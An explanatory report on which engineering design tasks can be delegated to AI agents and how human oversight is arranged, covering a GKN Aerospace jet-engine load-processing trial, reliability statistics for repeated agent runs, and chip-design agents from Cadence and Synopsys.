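# Which engineering design tasks can be handed to AI agents now, and where human oversight should remain

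## Design tasks, delegation and the two kinds of oversight

Engineering design is the work of turning a need into a description complete enough for someone else to build from. Engineers have long used software for parts of this work. Computer-aided design (CAD) programs store the geometry of a part, and solvers compute its stresses, temperatures or flows, but a person chooses each command or writes the list of commands in advance. AI agents choose the commands themselves. An engineer can therefore hand over a whole task, not just a calculation, and must decide which tasks to hand over and how closely to supervise them.

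### From a need to a signed drawing

The design of a metal bracket that holds a 12-kilogram pump to a machine's frame begins with requirements. The bracket must hold the pump through a shock of five times gravity, a load of about 590 newtons. It must also fit the frame's existing bolt holes, weigh less than 400 grams and resist salt water. Someone has to collect these requirements from the pump's supplier, from standards and from the customer, who may have forgotten to mention some of them.

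At the concept stage, the engineer uses sketches and rough calculations to compare ways of meeting the requirements, such as a bent steel sheet or a machined aluminium block. At the analysis stage, the engineer simplifies the shape of the preferred design, divides it into thousands of small elements, applies the loads and runs a solver to compute the stress in each element. Much of this stage is clerical work, such as converting a supplier's load table into the solver's format, running forty load cases and collecting the worst results. At the detailing stage, the engineer specifies everything the workshop needs to know, including bend radii, hole tolerances, the coating and the parts list.

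Verification means checking that the design meets its specification. For the bracket, this involves comparing the computed stress with the limit, running a design-rule check (software that flags problems such as a hole too close to an edge) and perhaps testing a prototype on a shaking table. Sign-off, the last stage, is the recorded decision by a named person to accept the design for use, manufacture or construction. The stages overlap in practice, and the engineer often returns to the concept after a bad stress result.

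Validation checks whether the specification itself describes what the customer needs. Suppose the pump's motor shakes the bracket thirty times a second, but nobody wrote vibration into the requirements. The bracket can pass every test at 590 newtons and still crack from fatigue within months. More verification would not help, because it only checks the bracket against the written requirements. An agent can test its own work against the specification it received, often very thoroughly. It can also raise doubts about the specification, but it usually can't run a test that would settle them.

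### What makes a program an agent

An AI agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop to reach a goal someone has set. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, describes a cycle in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, until it meets a stopping condition. An agent with the goal of getting the bracket under 400 grams might open the CAD file, thin one wall, run the solver and find too much stress at the bend. It might then add a rib, without being told to, and run the solver again.

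An ordinary CAD command does one thing the same way each time. A script runs many commands in an order its programmer fixed beforehand. Adding a language model to the script does not by itself change this. *Building effective agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes workflows, in which models and tools follow code paths set by a developer, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. The guide recommends workflows for well-defined tasks that need predictability, and agents for open-ended problems where the number of steps can't be predicted. By this definition, much of what engineering firms sell or describe as an agent may be a workflow, and often works better as one.

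Letting an agent choose its own steps has two drawbacks. One is that errors can compound. If a task takes twenty steps and the agent gets each of them right 98 percent of the time, independently, all twenty come out right only about two times in three. This success rate is too low an estimate where a wrong step produces a visible failure, since an agent that reads an error message can try again. It is a fair estimate for silent errors, which stop nothing and raise no warning. If the supplier gives the bracket's load as 133 pounds-force and the agent enters 133 newtons, the solver runs normally and returns acceptably low stresses for a bracket sized to less than a quarter of the real load.

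The other drawback is that results vary. Language models normally pick each word partly at random from a range of likely ones, so the same request can produce a rib in one run and a thicker flange in the next. Both may be sound designs, but a single good run is much weaker evidence of reliability for an agent than for a script.

### Approving, watching and inspecting

Delegation means having someone or something else carry out a task. An engineer who delegates the bracket can arrange oversight in several ways.

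Under human-in-the-loop oversight, a person must approve each consequential step before it takes effect. The agent proposes the load cases and waits while the engineer notices the pounds and corrects them. It then proposes a material and waits again. Under human-on-the-loop oversight, the agent proceeds without waiting for approval, while a person monitors it and can intervene. The engineer follows the agent's log as it tries different thicknesses, and stops it on seeing that it is heading for a wall that the workshop cannot bend. In end review, a person inspects only the finished result, here the model, drawing and stress report that the agent produced overnight.

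Writers on AI use "human in the loop" loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the term to three separate traditions: aviation, where the person in the loop prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where that person authorises the action; and machine learning, where people supply labels and corrections for training. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, apply the term to everything from approving or rejecting an action to monitoring without intervention. So a firm can promise a human in the loop without saying whether anyone can stop an action. An outsider can test the promise if the term is used in its narrow sense, that a person approves an action before it takes effect.

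Even in the narrow sense, approval protects only against errors the approver can see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in a low-level command, while someone who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. In the bracket example, the plan "apply supplier loads, then optimise thickness" looks sound but doesn't show the unit error. If the agent has already done something irreversible before it asks for approval, the approver can no longer prevent it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that an approval gate provides no oversight at all if people pass it as a matter of routine. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes that routine easy to fall into.

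Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asks before each action but lets users approve all actions automatically. Newer users chose automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns against 5 percent for newer users. They had moved from in-the-loop to on-the-loop oversight. Anthropic concludes that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety. That may be right, but the figures measure how often users interrupted, not how many errors they caught, and Anthropic sells the agent. Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to test, and that the shift may be slower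 where checking the output takes as much expertise as producing it. Much mechanical and structural design takes that much expertise to check.

### Scales of autonomy

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely operated underwater vehicles at MIT and set out ten levels of automation, from a human doing everything to a computer doing the whole job and informing the human only if it decides to. Levels 5 to 7 are the useful ones here. At level 5, the computer acts only if the human approves, which is human-in-the-loop. At level 6, it gives the human enough time to stop the action, which comes close to human-on-the-loop. At level 7, it does the job and reports afterwards, leaving the human with only end review.

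*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces how this scale led to the levels of driving automation and then to recent scales for AI agents. The European aviation regulator also has its own AI levels. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a refinement that matters for design work: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting could each have a different level of automation. An agent might collect the bracket's loads unsupervised but have no say in the choice between steel and aluminium.

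*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy for language-model agents, each based on the user's role. The table applies these levels to the bracket.

| Role of the user | What happens on the bracket |
|---|---|
| Operator | The engineer runs the design and calls on the agent for single jobs, such as a table of material strengths |
| Collaborator | Both work on the same model; the engineer can edit or take over any part of the agent's work |
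| Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the engineer for knowledge or preferences, such as how much cost a lighter part is worth |
| Approver | The agent does the work and comes to the engineer only when it cannot proceed or needs consent to a consequential action, such as releasing the drawing |
| Observer | The agent does everything; the engineer can read its activity log and has an emergency off-switch |

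The approver is the clearest case of a human in the loop. The observer fits the human on the loop less well, because in Feng and colleagues' scheme the observer can only shut the agent down, not redirect it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts the same five roles to government offices and lets the observer intervene, which is closer to what an engineer supervising a long solver campaign would want.

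Safin and Balta also distinguish two ways of involving the approver. A checkpoint is a pause at a fixed step, whatever the agent has produced. An escalation is a pause that the agent starts itself because its confidence is low or its inputs contradict each other. Escalation saves the approver a great deal of attention, but it misses errors the agent has not detected. The agent that misread the pounds had no reason to escalate, but a checkpoint on the load table would have shown the number to someone who knows roughly what a pump weighs.

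These levels describe an agent's autonomy, which Feng and colleagues treat as a design decision separate from capability. Even a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can run unattended on a small, well-defined job. *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) treats autonomy as dependent on the task, the context and how people and agents work together, so one agent can have different levels on the same project. The firm that deploys an agent is therefore responsible for choosing its level of autonomy, and cannot justify that choice by the model's capability alone.

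An agent's ability still limits which choices are sensible. The more autonomy an agent has, the fewer chances people get to correct it. Safin and Balta give the example of a public office whose agent sorts incoming documents and emails them to the right department. Its designers considered having an expert confirm every email, but dropped the idea once the classifier was accurate enough and kept human review only for low-confidence items. However, a misdirected email is a minor failure, and its recipient will probably notice the mistake.

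### Four questions for every case

General test scores are weak evidence of how reliably an agent does a specific task, such as calculating loads for brackets, and an average can hide variation between runs. A stricter measure, pass^k, counts a task as passed only if the agent does it correctly in all k independent runs. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten will succeed in all of eight such runs only 43 percent of the time.

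Macedo ranks five kinds of check for catching errors. At the top are deterministic checks, which are tests by conventional software that give the same answer every time. Next come written rules that software can apply to the output, then slower tests in the field, then a second model acting as judge. Last is a human checkpoint, which Macedo counts as supervision, not verification. Of the fifty published agent loops Macedo examined, 70 percent relied mainly on the top two kinds. Most engineering software offers many such checks, but each catches only the kind of error it tests for. For example, a design-rule check will always flag a hole too near the edge but will never flag a bracket designed for the wrong load.

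How much oversight a task needs depends on how bad an error would be and whether it can be undone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for people who build agents, offers the rule of thumb that irreversible actions should always wait for approval and most reversible ones can go ahead, with extra scrutiny for actions that are costly or unfamiliar or that have effects outside the system. Its examples are actions like deleting files and sending emails. The rule is harder to apply to design, because nearly everything an agent does to a CAD model is reversible until the drawing is sent out. A wall that is too thin takes a minute to fix on the screen, but after the workshop has cut five thousand parts it means a scrapped batch, and once the pump is running it could injure someone.

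Engineers remain responsible for the tasks they delegate to an agent, just as they do for the results they get from a solver. The engineer who signs off the bracket is responsible for it, whether the stress report came from a colleague, a subcontractor or a model. US licensing rules go further and require "responsible charge" over the work itself. But agents can make responsibility harder to trace. Safin and Balta observe that as agents act more independently, the chain between a decision and a human decision-maker becomes longer and less transparent, and that errors from an agent working under another agent are harder to attribute than a person's. An engineer who signs off the next morning may know that the stress is below the limit but not where the load came from.

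## Processing loads for a jet-engine part at GKN Aerospace

GKN Aerospace's engine division in Trollhättan, Sweden, makes components for several jet-engine manufacturers and must show by analysis that each component can bear the loads of flight. *DUCTILE* (Pradas Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) describes a trial in which an agent took over some of this work for the turbine rear structure, a fixed frame behind the engine's last turbine stage. The study appeared as a preprint in March 2026, and the *Journal of Mechanical Design* published a revised version in July.

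The engine manufacturer holds the model of the whole engine and uses it to compute the loads on each component. GKN receives a file of load cases, each describing one situation, such as a gust or a manoeuvre. A load case lists three forces and three moments (twisting loads) at every attachment point. In the trial, a design change in a neighbouring component had led the manufacturer to issue new loads. The shape of the turbine rear structure, its finite element mesh and the analysis method stayed the same.

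Someone then has to turn the new file into input for the solver, ANSYS, following GKN's written procedure for this type of analysis, which the company calls a design practice. The work includes converting units, picking out the critical load cases, writing one solver file for each and comparing the new loads with the old ones. The load tool used in the trial, ductile-loads, selects the critical cases by a rule defined in its *API Reference*. For each force and moment at each point, it keeps the load case with the highest value, and also the one with the lowest value if that is negative. This left six load cases in the trial.

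Engineering firms usually automate such work with scripts, which break when a supplier changes a file's format. Firms then either add more rules, which create new ways for the script to fail, or have an expert repair each case by hand. Pradas Gómez and colleagues call this automation brittle and named their alternative DUCTILE, after the opposite property of metals.

### An agent that plans and tools that calculate

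DUCTILE uses a language model for interpretation and engineering software that the company has already verified for calculation. The engineer states the task in ordinary language. The agent fetches the design practice, inspects the input files, reads the documentation of the tools it may need and plans the steps. It then writes and runs a short script that calls the tools, and reads the results.

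The agent looks up information about turbine structures and GKN's methods each time, rather than having it in its standing instructions, so GKN can revise a design practice without rewriting the agent.

Pradas Gómez and colleagues illustrate the reason for the split with a question about the strength of a common titanium alloy at 400 °C. A model answering from memory gives 880 megapascals, the room-temperature value, while one that queries a materials database gives 620. The first answer would overstate the metal's strength by about 40 percent, and a reader could not tell from its wording that it was wrong.

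In the trial, the agent presumably did part of the processing with its own script instead of the verified tool, ductile-loads. The task required it to read a data format that the tool does not use, rename attachment points and scale just one of the three forces. The ductile-loads documentation lists no function for any of these steps. The tool reads its own data files only in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and its scaling function multiplies all forces and moments by the same factor. The agent's code is new each time and the earlier verification of the tool does not cover it, so someone has to read it.

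The tool was also convenient. Its public package page labels it as certified under a design quality management system but also describes it as a sample tool for the DUCTILE paper, and the ductile-loads overview calls it a demo package. Its makers published a second version of its documentation for language models. Both people and agents often find older in-house software much harder to learn from its documentation.

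### Four changes in the delivery

The new load delivery differed from the previous one in four ways. Pradas Gómez and colleagues chose these differences to represent changes that regularly take GKN's engineers hours of work.

| What changed | What happens if nobody deals with it | Silent error? |
|---|---|---|
| The file is in YAML, another text format, instead of JSON | The load tool cannot read the file | No |
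| Loads are in imperial units instead of SI units | The solver runs with the wrong loads | Yes |
| Attachment points are named left and right instead of port and starboard | The solver run fails later, because the model has no points with these names | No |
| The manufacturer asks for a factor of 1.04 on all forces in the x direction | The solver runs with these forces about 4 percent too low | Yes |

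No software can detect the unit error once the loads are in the file that goes to ANSYS, the solver, because that file contains only numbers. As ductile-loads' *Input/Output Formats* shows, the JSON file must state its units, but a line in the ANSYS file might set a force of 100 without specifying newtons or pounds.

One pound-force is 4.448 newtons. Suppose an attachment point carries 10,000 pounds-force, or about 44,500 newtons. If the script reads the number as newtons, the solver applies 10,000 newtons, which is 22 percent of the real load. Stress is proportional to load in a linear analysis, so a spot that would reach 450 megapascals appears to reach about 101, and a part that is going to crack passes with a large margin.

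Moments can be wrong in the opposite direction, because one pound-inch is only 0.113 newton-metres. A moment in pound-inches that the script reads as newton-metres comes out almost nine times too large. The imperial force unit in ductile-loads is a thousand pounds-force, so a "10" with no unit, read as newtons, would be 4,448 times too small. An engineer who looked at the number would probably notice the error, but the solver would still run normally.

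The selection of critical load cases does not reveal the errors either. Multiplying every value of one force by the same positive number does not change which load cases have the highest and lowest values. Both silent errors therefore leave the same six load cases selected, in files with the right names.

Comparing the new loads with the old ones could give false reassurance if the script labels pounds as newtons. The yes-or-no test in ductile-loads checks whether the new loads go outside the range of the old ones. With this error, a force that acts in both directions would shrink to a range well inside the old one, so the test would find no excess. The comparison also reports percentage differences, and an engineer who reads them would catch the error because they would show a drop of 78 percent at one point after another.

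A missing 1.04 factor is harder to catch. The manufacturer communicated the factor separately from the load data, and new loads might differ from old ones by well over 4 percent. The omission would matter if the part had a margin of only 3 percent. No check on the numbers alone would find it, so whoever does the task has to read the instruction and apply the factor.

The renamed attachment points stop the solver, but a wrong repair would let it run. If the script matches "left" with "starboard", every name exists in the model and the solver applies each load to the wrong side. Using an agent that can repair visible failures, rather than a script that just stops, therefore adds the risk of turning those failures into errors that trigger no warning.

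### One plan approved, or every step

Two GKN engineers did the load-processing task with the same agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Code. The first had worked with agents before and delegated the whole task. The engineer pointed the agent to the task description and asked for a plan. The agent read the procedure, the previous analysis and the new files, found all four deviations and proposed a seven-step plan to handle them. After the engineer approved the plan, the agent wrote and ran a script, and produced the six solver files, a table of extreme loads and a comparison with the previous analysis. The engineer inspected the script and the files before accepting them.

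Human oversight here consisted of approving the plan and reviewing the work at the end. Approving the plan helped because the agent had opened the input files before writing it. In the bracket example, approval did not help because the plan did not mention units. A firm that relies on plan approval should insist that the agent open the input files first, since a plan written from the task description alone could not have mentioned the pounds.

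The second engineer, who had not worked with agents before, asked the agent to read the inputs, then to process a single load case, and checked each result before requesting the next step. This is human-in-the-loop oversight in the narrow sense. The final files were identical to the first engineer's.

The matching results show that the agent could work under either style of supervision, but not which style is safer. Pradas Gómez and colleagues report no agent mistake that an engineer had to catch in either session, so the trial did not test whether either engineer would catch one. It also did not compare how long the task takes with and without the agent. The researchers call the two sessions illustrative and propose a controlled study in which the same engineers work both ways, to measure accuracy, time and confidence.

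Both engineers found the agent's actions easy to follow. The second also learned the task while supervising the agent, which Pradas Gómez and colleagues take as evidence that supervision and learning can coexist. Elsewhere in the article, they worry that engineers may lose skills and tire of supervision, and one person's session is too little evidence to resolve those concerns.

### Ten runs without an engineer

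Pradas Gómez and colleagues also tested the agent alone. They rebuilt it in another framework, Pydantic-AI, and gave it one fixed message asking it to prepare the loads, build the finite element model and solve it. They used a mock connection in place of the computing cluster that runs ANSYS, so the runs are probably weak evidence of how the agent would handle a real solver failure. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and handled all four deviations correctly in each of ten runs from the same starting point.

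In a variant of the test, the message included an instruction to stop and alert the engineer if the inputs did not match the design practice. The agent found the four deviations, stopped before using the load tool and returned a summary of its findings. It passed this test ten times out of ten too.

Based on this result, a firm could let the agent repair a file format by itself but have it stop at anything that changes the value of a load. This rule depends on the agent noticing the change, which the trial tested on only these four.

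The grading method changed between the two versions of the study. In the March preprint by Pradas Gómez and colleagues, the reference answer was the first engineer's output, which the agent had helped to produce and a GKN expert had independently checked. Each run had to pass two tests. Opus 4.6 judged whether the script dealt with all four deviations, and conventional software compared the final load values with the reference.

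With this design, if the agent had made an error that the expert overlooked, ten runs with the same error would have counted as ten passes. The journal version largely removes this problem because the expert defined the correct result and read the full log and output of every run. The AI judge was kept only as an exploratory addition.

The AI judge agreed with the expert in every case, but this is weak evidence that it works, because no run failed and a judge that approved everything would have scored the same. To test whether the judge can detect a missing 1.04 factor, researchers would have to give it scripts that leave the factor out. Pradas Gómez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that the judge is valid for engineering work, and that a judge from the same model family as the agent may favour the agent's answers.

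### How much ten passes prove

DUCTILE measures reliability with pass^k, which *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability (2026)* traces to work by Shunyu Yao and colleagues. The agent passed every run with k = 10, but a simple calculation shows that ten passes are too few to make its reliability nearly certain.

Suppose the agent does the task correctly with probability p each time. The probability of k passes in k runs is then p multiplied by itself k times, or p^k. An agent with p = 0.75, which fails one time in four, would still pass ten times in a row in about 5.6 percent of such trials. To find the lowest p that is still reasonably compatible with an unbroken series of passes, statisticians commonly set the probability of the series at 5 percent and solve for p:

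p^k = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/k)

For k = 10 this gives 0.74, so ten passes in ten runs show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the agent succeeds at least 74 percent of the time. Its true success rate may be far higher.

| Passes without a failure | Success rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | at least 37% |
| 5 | at least 55% |
| 10 | at least 74% |
| 29 | at least 90% |
| 299 | at least 99% |

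As a rule of thumb for larger k, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/k after k runs without a failure. Supporting a success rate of 99.9 percent would therefore take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

Pradas Gómez and colleagues give this formula and compare it with how aerospace firms establish the strength of materials. A material's "B-basis" strength is one that 90 percent of specimens exceed, at 95 percent confidence. For "A-basis", the share is 99 percent. An agent would need 29 straight passes to meet the equivalent of B-basis and 299 for A-basis. DUCTILE recommends only three runs during development and at least ten before deployment, and more runs if the task is critical or the agent is more autonomous. An agent that fails half the time would pass three runs in a row one time in eight.

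The researchers justify the low numbers partly by the cost of each run. They also argue that the agent doesn't need to reach A-basis reliability alone, because the engineer still reviews the output and answers for it, and GKN's usual quality procedures still apply.

This is a reasonable defence if the review works. Suppose the agent's failure rate were 26 percent, the highest rate consistent with ten passes, and the engineer caught nine errors in ten. About 2.6 percent of the results would still be wrong after review. To reduce that to one in a thousand, the engineer would have to catch 99.6 percent of the errors. The trial did not measure how many errors reviewers catch, so it can't show how safe the agent is when combined with review.

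In the journal version, Pradas Gómez and colleagues report that they noticed they were relying too much on the agent during development. They were more tempted to accept its output when a second agent had reviewed it, and they would read the conclusion before examining the log. They suggest planting errors in the agent's answers to keep engineers alert, much as airports insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans, but they have not tested this.

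*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services (2026)* also makes the number of runs in agent testing depend on risk. It recommends adding runs where results vary or mistakes have greater consequences, and setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. In engineering, a threshold fixed in advance would stop a project team from deciding afterwards that nine out of ten was good enough.

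### One delivery, one configuration

Repeating one task measures only how much the agent varies on that task, so even 299 passes on this delivery would not show whether it can handle GKN's next load file. That file may have a missing attachment point, two load cases with the same name or a sign convention that nobody wrote down. Pradas Gómez and colleagues state that their confidence figures do not extend to other prompts, tools, documents or scenarios.

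A firm with a limited budget would learn more from testing many deliveries once each than from testing one delivery many times. If GKN drew 29 past deliveries at random and the agent handled all of them correctly, the same formula would support a success rate of at least 90 percent across deliveries of that kind. Repeated runs are still useful for a delivery where the agent's results vary. Pradas Gómez and colleagues expect a mature set of test cases to grow to hundreds, including unusual ones, with domain experts maintaining the correct answers.

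The results also apply to only one configuration of the agent. DUCTILE requires a firm to repeat the tests after any change to the model, prompt, tools or documentation, and to record the exact version of each so that engineers can trace a changed result to its cause. With 200 test cases run ten times each, every change means 2,000 runs to grade. No expert can read that many logs, so the grading has to rely on numerical comparisons and AI judges. The validity of those judges would matter much more than in the trial.

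The agent needs new tests when its underlying model changes. Anthropic's smaller models invented facts, built further errors on earlier ones and lost information in long documents. Pradas Gómez and colleagues solved these problems by moving from the smallest model, Haiku, to the mid-sized Sonnet and then to the largest, Opus. A firm that later switched back to a cheaper model could bring the same problems back.

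Other failures came from the agent's tools and documents. Some tools had wrong descriptions, which led the agent to fetch the wrong document. One GKN document and another it referred to gave conflicting settings for the computing cluster. The design practice also left out steps that experienced engineers do from memory, so the team had to write them down. The agent therefore got its perfect score using repaired documents. Pradas Gómez and colleagues did not test it on contradictory documents, but they expect it would do worse with them. They consider such contradictions normal in companies where many people have written procedures over decades.

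The task also suited a language model because it used only text and numbers and proceeded linearly from input to output. It involved no spatial work, such as creating geometry, dividing it into elements or judging a coloured stress plot. *VFEAgent (2026)* reviews several earlier agents that run a whole finite element analysis and finds that most of them cannot interpret engineering drawings and have difficulty with non-linear behaviour, such as metal that stays bent. *CAX-Agent (2026)*, which covers agents that write ANSYS commands, notes that good code from language models can still fail under strict execution rules. DUCTILE avoids part of this problem by having ductile-loads write the load commands.

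The people who tested the method also had an interest in it. According to the preprint, the lead author is a permanent GKN employee whose salary the company paid, and the journal version lists GKN as a funder. Such ties are common in industrial research, and without them the team might not have had access to the engineers and procedures. The team has published its transcripts, tools and test scripts, so others can check the work.

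No other manufacturer seems to have published a repetition of the trial. The closest related work comes from the same group. In *A team of three* (2025), Pradas Gómez and three co-authors had proposed a way to divide ownership of design tasks between engineers and language models, and used an industry survey to check whether practitioners understood it. Lundahl and Gabriel interviewed nine GKN engineers about using such models for their thesis, *Systematic Design and Integration of Large Language Model Tools for Engineering Analysis* (2025), which Pradas Gómez supervised. Neither study adds an independent measurement of how reliably an agent processes loads.

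### The case for judging agents by tests

Aerospace firms expect design software to give the same output every time for the same input, but an agent's output can vary. Pradas Gómez and colleagues therefore expect opposition to using agents in certification work. They argue that firms should accept or reject an agent based on its results in tests of the specific task, without requiring determinism in advance.

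They mainly argue that the agent is flexible and occasionally makes errors for the same reason, which is that it isn't limited to fixed rules. A program with that limit can't adapt to a format its programmer never saw. They add that rule-based systems are less transparent than they appear, because the chains of rules grow too long for the engineers who use them to trace.

The four deviations support this argument. Determinism makes an error easier to reproduce and diagnose, but it doesn't make a result correct. A deterministic script that reads pounds as newtons makes the same mistake on every run.

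The researchers also appeal to history, noting that statistical methods in AI overtook hand-written rules once computing power and data allowed, and that John von Neumann showed in 1956 how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts through redundancy. This argument is less convincing because redundancy works best when the parts fail independently, and ten copies of one model may all misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. A second agent reviewing the first has the same limitation if both use the same model.

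Determinism also helps auditors. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability (2026)* distinguishes reaching the same outcome each time from taking a similar path to it, and notes that varying paths make compliance audits harder. DUCTILE deliberately tests only the outcome. To compensate, it logs every step and stores the generated script with the inputs and results.

Storing the script resolves much of the objection, because the script is ordinary code that produces the same six load files each time it runs on the same input. An engineer can read it, look for the unit conversion and the 1.04 factor, and run it again a year later. The agent may still write a faulty script for the next delivery. Until a firm has tested the agent on many different deliveries, an engineer should approve the list of deviations before the agent processes anything, and read the script before the loads go to the solver.

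## Designing and verifying chips

Agents do more in chip design than GKN's agent, which prepared the inputs for one calculation. Software companies now offer agents that write, test and correct chip designs, and several groups have had agents design whole processors. Chip designers can hand over this much because they have more deterministic checks than most engineers do. But nearly all of these checks compare the design with someone's interpretation of the specification, so a design based on a misreading can pass every check.

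### From specification to silicon

A chip's specification describes what the chip must do, how fast and with how much power. One part might cover a watchdog timer, a circuit that restarts a processor when its software freezes. The software sends the watchdog a signal at regular intervals, and the specification requires a restart after 1,000 clock cycles without a signal.

Designers turn the specification into code in a hardware language such as Verilog. The code looks like a program but describes circuits that all operate at once. Engineers call it RTL (register-transfer level) because it describes how data move between the chip's registers, which are small memory cells, at each tick of the clock. In this code, the watchdog is a counter that goes up by one at each tick and resets to zero at each signal.

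The next step is verification, by simulation or formal proof. In simulation, test code called a testbench feeds inputs to a software copy of the circuit and compares the outputs with the expected ones. One test might withhold the signal for 1,000 cycles and check that the processor restarts. Simulation tests only the cases someone thought of, so teams also measure coverage, the share of the code and of the listed situations that their tests exercise. In formal verification, an engineer states a property, for example that the watchdog never restarts the processor early, and a tool tries to prove it for every possible sequence of inputs or find a counterexample. On large designs, the tool may run out of time before it does either.

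Other software then converts the code into logic gates, places them and wires them together, producing a layout file in GDSII format. Tools then run the final checks: whether every signal arrives within one clock tick, whether the shapes obey the factory's minimum widths and spacings, and whether the layout contains the same circuit as the design. After sign-off, the team sends the file to the factory, a step called tape-out. The factory makes masks, the stencils it uses to print the circuit on silicon.

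Software can run or measure a chip design at nearly every stage because the design consists of code and geometry. A simulated logic gate does what the manufactured one will do, as long as its signals arrive on time, which a separate tool checks. An agent working on a chip therefore gets a clear pass or fail many times a day without asking anyone. The result of a stress simulation for a bracket, by contrast, depends on how an engineer simplified the shape and modeled its supports.

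The industry has also had a strong financial reason to build these checks. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the cost of one mask set for the newest factories at more than $30 million, and that of a leading-edge chip at more than $400 million over 18 to 36 months. A software company can patch a bug, but a chip company may have to change the design, pay for new masks and wait for the factory again, which engineers call a re-spin.

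Few chips work the first time. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5 percent of respondents working on custom chips reported success with their first silicon, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. The survey had 320 participants in this group, so the figure represents about 16 people if all of them answered. Many participants work on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to verify. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* gives a historical rate of around 30 percent, but Siemens EDA changed how it recruits participants between 2022 and 2024, which makes the longer trend less certain.

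The 5 percent is the nearest thing to a human baseline, although the teams behind it had some help from AI. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* found that 82.8 percent of participants use some form of AI or machine learning in verification beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0 percent call it broadly integrated. Logic errors do not explain all the failures. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* notes that even when every block is correct and every formal property passes, a product can fail because of an unwritten assumption about the whole system.

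### What Cadence means by Level 5

Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens are the three large suppliers of chip design software. In February 2026, Cadence launched the ChipStack AI Super Agent, which writes hardware code and testbenches, plans and runs tests, and fixes the bugs it finds (Cadence, 2026). Cadence claims that the agent raises productivity by up to ten times.

The same announcement includes results from customers. Tenstorrent, which designs processors, tried ChipStack for three months on three critical blocks and reported that verification time fell by up to a factor of four. Altera reported that verification effort fell by about a factor of ten "in some areas", and Qualcomm was still evaluating the product and gave no number. Tenstorrent's result is the most informative because it includes the length of the trial and the number of blocks. But the fourfold reduction is the best case,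 and Tenstorrent did not report an average, how many bugs the agent missed or how long engineers spent checking its work.

In June, Cadence (2026) announced that ChipStack had reached "Level-5 autonomy". It said that agents running hundreds of simulations and formal checks would make verification at the chip company NVIDIA more than 40 times faster and cut a typical five-week loop to less than a day. Both figures describe the same speedup, since a fortieth of five weeks is 21 hours. Cadence did not name the design, describe the work that filled the five weeks or say whether the faster loop found the same bugs. It planned to give the Level-5 version to early-access customers in the second half of 2026.

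Making verification 40 times faster would also speed up the whole project by far less. According to Siemens EDA's summary of its survey, *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), verification takes roughly half of project time. If the other half stays the same, making all verification four times faster shortens a project by 37.5 percent, and making it 40 times faster shortens it by 49 percent. Most of the remaining time goes to work the agent has not sped up, including people's decisions about what to build.

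Cadence's *The Rise of the Autonomous Engineer* (2026) describes engineers who can observe, guide and intervene, although the word "autonomous" suggests that nobody supervises the agent. It says that the system keeps humans "engaged for oversight and final signoff". This amounts to human-on-the-loop oversight while the agent works, followed by a human decision at the end.

Cadence borrowed the idea of five levels from self-driving cars. Its *Understanding Agentic AI and Its Future in Autonomous Design* (2025) describes a Level 5 car as one whose driver still sets the destination and intervenes as needed. On the car industry's own scale, a Level 5 car needs nobody ready to intervene, so Cadence's version is less autonomous. Cadence's 2025 definition had agents coordinating verification, layout and analogue design. ChipStack covers less of the chip flow, from specification to verification,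 and a separate Cadence agent handles layout.

### How Synopsys counts its levels

Synopsys also has five levels. Its chief executive, Ghazi (2025), set them out in *How AgentEngineer Technology Will Transform Engineering Workflows*. Nenni (2026) reported a more detailed version, from a speech Ghazi gave in March 2026, in *Agentic AI and the Future of Engineering*.

| Level | Cadence | Synopsys |
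|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine learning tunes existing design tools | A copilot helps engineers use the tools |
| 2 | A language model answers questions and writes code on request | Each agent does one task, and the engineer coordinates them |
| 3 | A reasoning model splits a problem into steps and uses the tools' feedback | Groups of agents coordinate with each other |
| 4 | Connected agents work across several tools | A higher-level agent directs the others and adapts the workflow |
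| 5 | Coordinated agents carry out the design and write its code and tests | Agents make key decisions, and engineers validate them at set checkpoints |

The two companies number their levels differently. Agents that coordinate with each other are at level 3 for Synopsys and level 4 for Cadence. Synopsys still treated level 5 as early exploration in March 2026, when it announced a level 4 system that writes hardware code from a description in ordinary language, generates testbenches and repeats verification until it meets its targets (Synopsys, 2026). Cadence calls much of that level 5. Synopsys stated that customers had doubled their productivity, with fivefold gains in select cases. Synopsys' *AgentEngineer your AI coworker* mentions human-in-the-loop checkpoints in the same system.

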